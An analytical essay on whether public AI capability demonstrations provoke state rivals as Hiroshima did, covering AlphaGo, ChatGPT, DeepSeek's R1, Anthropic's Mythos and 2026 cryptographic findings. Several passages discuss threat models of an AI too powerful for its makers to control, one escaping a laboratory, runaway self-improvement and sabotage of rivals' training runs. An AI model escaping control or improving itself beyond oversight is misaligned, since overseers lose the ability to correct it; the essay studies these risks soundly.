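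Both essays discuss the same exception, an AI system that improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. Alexander, writing before GPT-5 existed, was sceptical of this, and Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, which makes the exception harder to dismiss. If such rapid self-improvement is unlikely, benchmarks that show a narrow gap do little harm and help correct wild estimates, but if it is likely, both governments could treat them as a reason to cut corners.

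## Would demonstrating a decisive AI capability provoke rivals as Hiroshima did?

In June 1945 Beria had an accurate description of the American plutonium bomb and still suspected a hoax. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. If governments respond to AI the same way, a company that openly shows a decisive capability could speed up a rival more than years of leaks and benchmark scores would.

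Governments hear far more claims about foreign technology than they can respond to, so they discount most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responding to a rival's new capability takes 30 units of resources and brings a benefit worth 100 if the capability is real. An official who gives a spy's report a 20 per cent chance of being right expects a benefit of only 20, and does nothing. Once the rival demonstrates the capability in public, the official is almost certain it is real, so the expected benefit rises to nearly 100 and a response is easily justified.

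But an official who thought the report had a 50 per cent chance of being true would have responded before any demonstration, and so would a government that wanted the technology for its own reasons. So a rival's action after a demonstration is weak evidence of provocation unless it differs from what the rival was already planning.

### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game from China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book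 *AI Superpowers*.

However, China was already moving towards such a plan before the matches. In March 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed AI project called China Brain. That July the State Council listed AI among eleven priorities for its internet policy. The 2017 plan also followed an AI research strategy that the White House had published in October 2016. AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority and may have brought the plan forward, but it did not give Chinese officials the idea. The plan was much looser than Stalin's decree, since it set targets and left most of the spending to companies and local governments.

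OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists already knew about the technology. OpenAI had described GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, and a Beijing institute had announced a model with ten times as many parameters in June 2021. ChatGPT mainly showed that huge numbers of people wanted to use such a system. Baidu launched a rival chatbot in March 2023, and dozens of other Chinese companies followed.

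Companies seeking customers acted before China's government, which published draft rules for such services that April. Later that month, the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take general AI seriously and guard against its risks. The contest between the US and Chinese governments had begun before ChatGPT's release. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China eight weeks earlier.

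### DeepSeek's answer to OpenAI

The strongest evidence that a demonstration can provoke rivals is OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, so it can use more computing power on harder questions. Researchers had long suspected that this would help. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed the approach could work at scale, and that competitors then redirected their efforts "toward a confirmed target". DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

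Hiroshima helped Soviet physicists in the same way, by showing them that a bomb was possible. But DeepSeek, like the Soviets, did not start from nothing. It trained R1 using a reinforcement-learning method that it had published in February 2024, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its better attempts. The release of o1 probably helped DeepSeek decide which of its existing projects to speed up.

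DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

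Most of the spending was already planned. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, on 21 January. That was six days before the market fell and only one day after R1 came out, too soon for them to have negotiated a project of that size in response.

Still, all three conditions for a self-reinforcing race appear here on a small scale. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek responded, and OpenAI then moved up some releases. OpenAI did not change the scale of its effort, so its response was much weaker than Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

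### The models of 2026

None of these systems was a weapon, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed in 2026, came closer to being one. It can find flaws in software, link several of them into an attack, and exploit or patch them without human help. Anthropic initially withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

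In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Mythos the world's most dangerous model for cyberattacks and reported that OpenAI was close behind. That week the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was near, saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Officials told Axios they were concerned partly because Chinese and Japanese models had improved faster than intelligence agencies expected.

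Chinese analysts followed all this closely even though Anthropic does not offer its models in China. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates some of their reactions, including an argument that Project Glasswing had put China at a disadvantage. By August, officials in Beijing were privately worried that the United States could use Mythos against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. That report relies on unnamed sources, but Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes the same fear of an American model that China could not get.

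In a public article in September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, but he warned that some countries could now find large numbers of weaknesses and carry out complex attacks automatically.

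Chen's article is good evidence that officials at the top of the Chinese state noticed the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the demonstrations changed the state's priorities. He listed six major risks from AI, the first being that hostile forces would use it to spread rumours and threaten the Party's control. A day later the Cyberspace Administration of China released a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control over AI as a core risk. The framework is guidance rather than law, and the agency almost certainly began writing it before Chen's article appeared.

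China's public diplomacy has mostly responded to American attempts to hold it back. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's reply that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official could have found that statement more provocative than any test of a model.

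### An announcement without a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed a capability while trying to keep rivals from copying it. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Much of that cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes the product:

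$$N = p \times q$$

Anyone can use $N$ to encrypt a message, but recovering $p$ and $q$ from a large enough $N$ would take ordinary computers far too long. Someone who found a shortcut could read the messages. The companies did not name the systems in which they had found weaknesses. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Those standards use different mathematics, and American officials had adopted them to withstand future quantum computers.

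The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. But they moved up their deadline for switching their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

That secrecy was a change from July, when Anthropic described two earlier results in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how researchers used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

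The American government announced part of the December news three days before the companies did. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American communications and spies on foreign ones, urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported the warning the next day with little comment.

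Reporters at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing (2026) on 4 December asked about Nvidia, the United Nations and a video game, but not about cryptography. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain", but he was answering a question about a UN resolution. His silence on the cryptographic findings is very weak evidence of what the government thought of them, since nobody asked him about them.

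Chinese journalists paid more attention. Hu Dingkun (2026), a reporter for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, noticed that the American government's statements referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and inferred that more than one company had found more than one weakness. He also quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system, was affected. The Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell understood that the weaknesses could be exploited without a quantum computer.

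Hu read public statements as closely as Soviet translators had read the two editions of the Smyth Report. The companies withheld the method, but a careful reader could still learn roughly where to look. Prince's advice was a precaution and doesn't prove that the findings affect every version of either system.

A Chinese company had already been working in the same field. On 20 November MiniMax, an AI developer, announced that an unreleased model had found unknown flaws in several cryptographic designs and turned some theoretical attacks into practical ones. Its targets included schemes submitted to American standards competitions. Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology site, cited these results alongside the American ones as a sign that Chinese models were making breakthroughs too.

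MiniMax can't have been responding to the December statement, but it may have been responding to earlier American work. It tested its model on a benchmark that Anthropic researchers had helped create. China was also preparing its defences before December. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) describes PQMagic, a project that a Shanghai university and a group of state-owned companies launched in August to develop Chinese post-quantum algorithms for power grids, banks and telephone networks. A Chinese rush to replace old cryptography in 2027 would therefore partly continue existing policy.

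### How close is the parallel with 1945?

The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, so nobody had to trust Truman's word. Outsiders can't check the December findings in the same way. They have better evidence than a bare claim, because two competing companies reported similar discoveries, the US government backed them, and all three are now pressing for an expensive change. But a suspicious official in Beijing could still see the findings, as Beria readily would have, as a trick to rush other countries into adopting American standards before examining them.

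The announcement helps a rival even if it doesn't reveal a method. A team searching for a weakness in a cryptographic system normally doesn't know whether one exists. The companies have said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so a Chinese team can justify a longer and more expensive search.

The visible harm is hardly comparable, since the atomic bomb destroyed a city and the damage from the December news was mostly financial. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets and that officials and the companies worked together to calm people. Mythos had not led to visible disaster by September either. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, without a matching rise in attacks.

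In 1945 Truman also showed that he would use the weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly the opposite by restricting access to their findings and urging everyone to fix the flaws. But a Chinese official may care less about the companies' restraint than about their telling the US government first. A government that learns of a flaw in other countries' codes has a strong reason to read their messages secretly for as long as it can. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used these findings that way. But rivals could not see such use as they could see a bombing, so Chinese planners may have to assume it is happening.

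Rivals can also defend themselves this time. The Soviet Union had no defence against an atomic bomb, and its best available response was to build one. A country worried about broken cryptography can replace it, although this takes years across a whole economy and cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored. Even so, the obvious response to the December findings is a repair programme, which threatens nobody. Mythos can also be used for defence, because a model that finds flaws can help to fix them, though only for those with access.

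Copying is easier in AI, at least once a model is on sale and competitors can distil it. In the simplest version of distillation, a company adjusts its own model's weights, $\theta$, to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the stronger model's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the company's model gives that answer. The sum falls as the company's model gets better at imitating the stronger one.

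According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it blames on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, or about 670 per fraudulent account. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, Phoenix Television reported. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from its own efforts and from openness, and objected to politicizing technology.

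Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but Kurchatov still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers, transfers part of the finished product, because those answers contain some of what the developer paid a great deal to teach the stronger model. The copying company still needs chips and a capable model to start from, and it can't train on the answers of a model that only its developer can access.

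That last limit matters for the December findings. A rival that wants them has to steal them or make the same discoveries independently. Arbel and Tokson think theft is a serious danger, because AI companies keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than classified government sites. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security. But a mathematical shortcut takes far less information to describe than a plutonium works. It might fit into a short paper, and a researcher who understood it could reproduce it elsewhere from memory.

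The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, while DeepSeek took only four months to follow OpenAI's o1 with a reasoning model of its own. In June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Others quoted in the article doubted that benchmark scores showed China had solved its shortage of computing power, and the security expert Alex Stamos warned that Chinese developers might have very good models they had not shown.

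Rivals have less reason to panic when the gap is short. Stalin faced years of American nuclear monopoly during the peace negotiations that would settle Europe's borders, whereas a Chinese company that expects to match a new model by next summer can continue its work as before. A rival would have more reason to panic if a few months were enough to do something irreversible, such as copying a government's secrets or building an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. A gap can also last much longer where progress depends on factories. Arbel and Tokson cite leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, which have lasted for decades.

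Overall, AI demonstrations so far have clearly shown rivals what is possible but have done little to frighten them into a crash programme, whereas Hiroshima did both.

### Does racing for a decisive lead defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that anyone who expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to be decisive should refuse to race for it. A government would race because it expects such a system to let it overpower any rival, but the same assumption implies three dangers. The rival has reason to attack before the system is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower might also be too powerful for its makers to control. If they did control it, whoever gave the orders could overpower their own country's institutions as well.

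Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was holding back too. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $4q$ and racing is worth $3q + (1 - q)$, or $1 + 2q$. Holding back is better when

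$$4q > 1 + 2q, \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.5$$

A demonstration could change this calculation by showing that the rival is not holding back, which lowers $q$. It might also show that winning alone is more valuable than people had thought. If the 3 in the table becomes a 5, racing is worth $1 + 4q$, which is always more than the $4q$ from holding back, so trust no longer helps. But a demonstration might instead reveal that the technology is hard to control. If racing alone is worth only 1, a country should hold back whenever $q$ is above 0.25. Hiroshima showed Stalin the value of having the bomb and gave him little reason to worry that his own bomb might escape his control. An AI that quietly broke a rival's codes might have a similar effect, but one that broke out of a laboratory would give rivals reason to worry about controlling their own.

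Katzke and Futerman assume that governments will share their view of the danger, and this is the weak point in their argument. Trump evidently sees AI as a contest worth winning. If either side thinks accidents are unlikely, the version of the table with the 5 in it applies to that side.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that if one state made an open bid for AI dominance, others would try to stop it. They would begin with spying and hidden sabotage of its training runs and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Since every great power could do this, none could expect to win by racing ahead, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper criticises proposals for an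 AI Manhattan Project partly because a huge desert data centre would be an easy target.

The sinking of the heavy-water ferry and the bombing of Oranienburg give this idea some support, but both happened during a world war. In peacetime, the Soviet Union could not stop the Manhattan Project and copied it instead, and the United States did not attack the Soviet plants, although several generals wanted to.

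Sabotage would also be harder to target in AI, because satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing and a company can keep copies of its work elsewhere. A government would risk a war over an ordinary product if it attacked too early, but might be too late if it waited for certainty. Secret breakthroughs make this problem worse. Since the December statement, foreign governments have known that American companies have stronger models than those they sell, but not how much stronger.

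Arbel and Tokson also fear that a country might attack pre-emptively, possibly with nuclear weapons, if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its defences. But they doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm China, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked. If Chinese leaders are also confident that AI could not disarm them, they have much less reason to strike first.

A third group believes a clear lead is the best protection. *China's own Mythos is coming*, an opinion piece on the Financial Times' Chinese site, argues that American and allied cybersecurity "depends on maximising the US lead over China in AI". Amodei wants chip restrictions to continue because he fears a Chinese lead, though he also thinks slowing AI down worldwide will require China's cooperation. A large lead could give the front-runner time to be careful and make its rivals less willing to risk a fight.

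In the 1940s the United States had as clear a lead as possible, and this made Stalin hurry to build a bomb. The lead may also have discouraged him from starting a war, which defenders of a clear lead often care about more than slowing a rival's program. Their best reply to the Soviet example is that the United States couldn't keep the Soviet Union from acquiring what it needed, whereas export controls can limit China's supply of chips. Those controls slow China down, but they also give it a grievance and a reason to make its own chips. It is not clear which effect is larger over ten years.

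Finally, some people think AI spreads too gradually for any single demonstration to be decisive. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new capability changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. Arbel and Tokson, who stress how easily AI knowledge leaks, see no finish line. They also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each side takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent.

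AlphaGo, ChatGPT and R1 all fit this view fairly well. The December findings fit it less well, because an attacker can use a broken cipher without reorganising an economy. Slow adoption could help the attacker in this case, since defenders do have to reorganise one.

### What would tell these views apart?

Each position predicts something different about what rivals do after a demonstration.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
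|---|---|---|
| Racing defeats itself | Rivals speed up after each American advance, or both sides seek limits they can verify | One country gains a lasting advantage without conflict or loss of control |
| Rivals will sabotage | Attacks on leading laboratories increase as their models approach a decisive capability | A country pulls far ahead and nobody interferes |
| A clear lead deters | Rivals spend less on advanced models, or become more cautious, as the gap widens | Rivals launch crash programmes because the gap is widening |
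| AI spreads gradually | Spending stays on its earlier course and others soon match each advance | A single demonstration leads to a sharp change in budgets and orders |

Some of this evidence would be ambiguous. Spies already attack AI companies for commercial reasons, so a rise in hacking would not by itself confirm the theory of Hendrycks and his colleagues. Chinese AI spending was also growing before December. To isolate the effect of the announcement, an analyst could compare Chinese work on AI and cryptography with Chinese work on AI in an unrelated field. If, to use invented figures, the first grew by 80 per cent over the next year and the second by 50, the extra 30 percentage points would be a rough estimate of what the announcement added. Real figures would be hard to get because governments hide this kind of work.

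Official statements will be a poor guide to whether China is racing. Stalin belittled the bomb in public while he was building one. Better signs would be orders for chips and electricity, transfers of leading cryptographers into government laboratories, and sudden gaps in what Chinese mathematicians publish. The imagined futures in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* suggest that Beijing might also respond to an American demonstration without racing, by licensing its own strongest models more strictly or sharing them first with chosen organisations.

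The cryptographic results of 2026 also offer an unusually good test of whether withholding a method delays rivals. Anthropic published its July attacks in detail and kept the December ones secret. If a Chinese laboratory announces the December weaknesses by the summer of 2027, secrecy will have delayed rivals by only months. If none does, that won't prove the secrecy worked, because a laboratory that found the weaknesses could also keep quiet.
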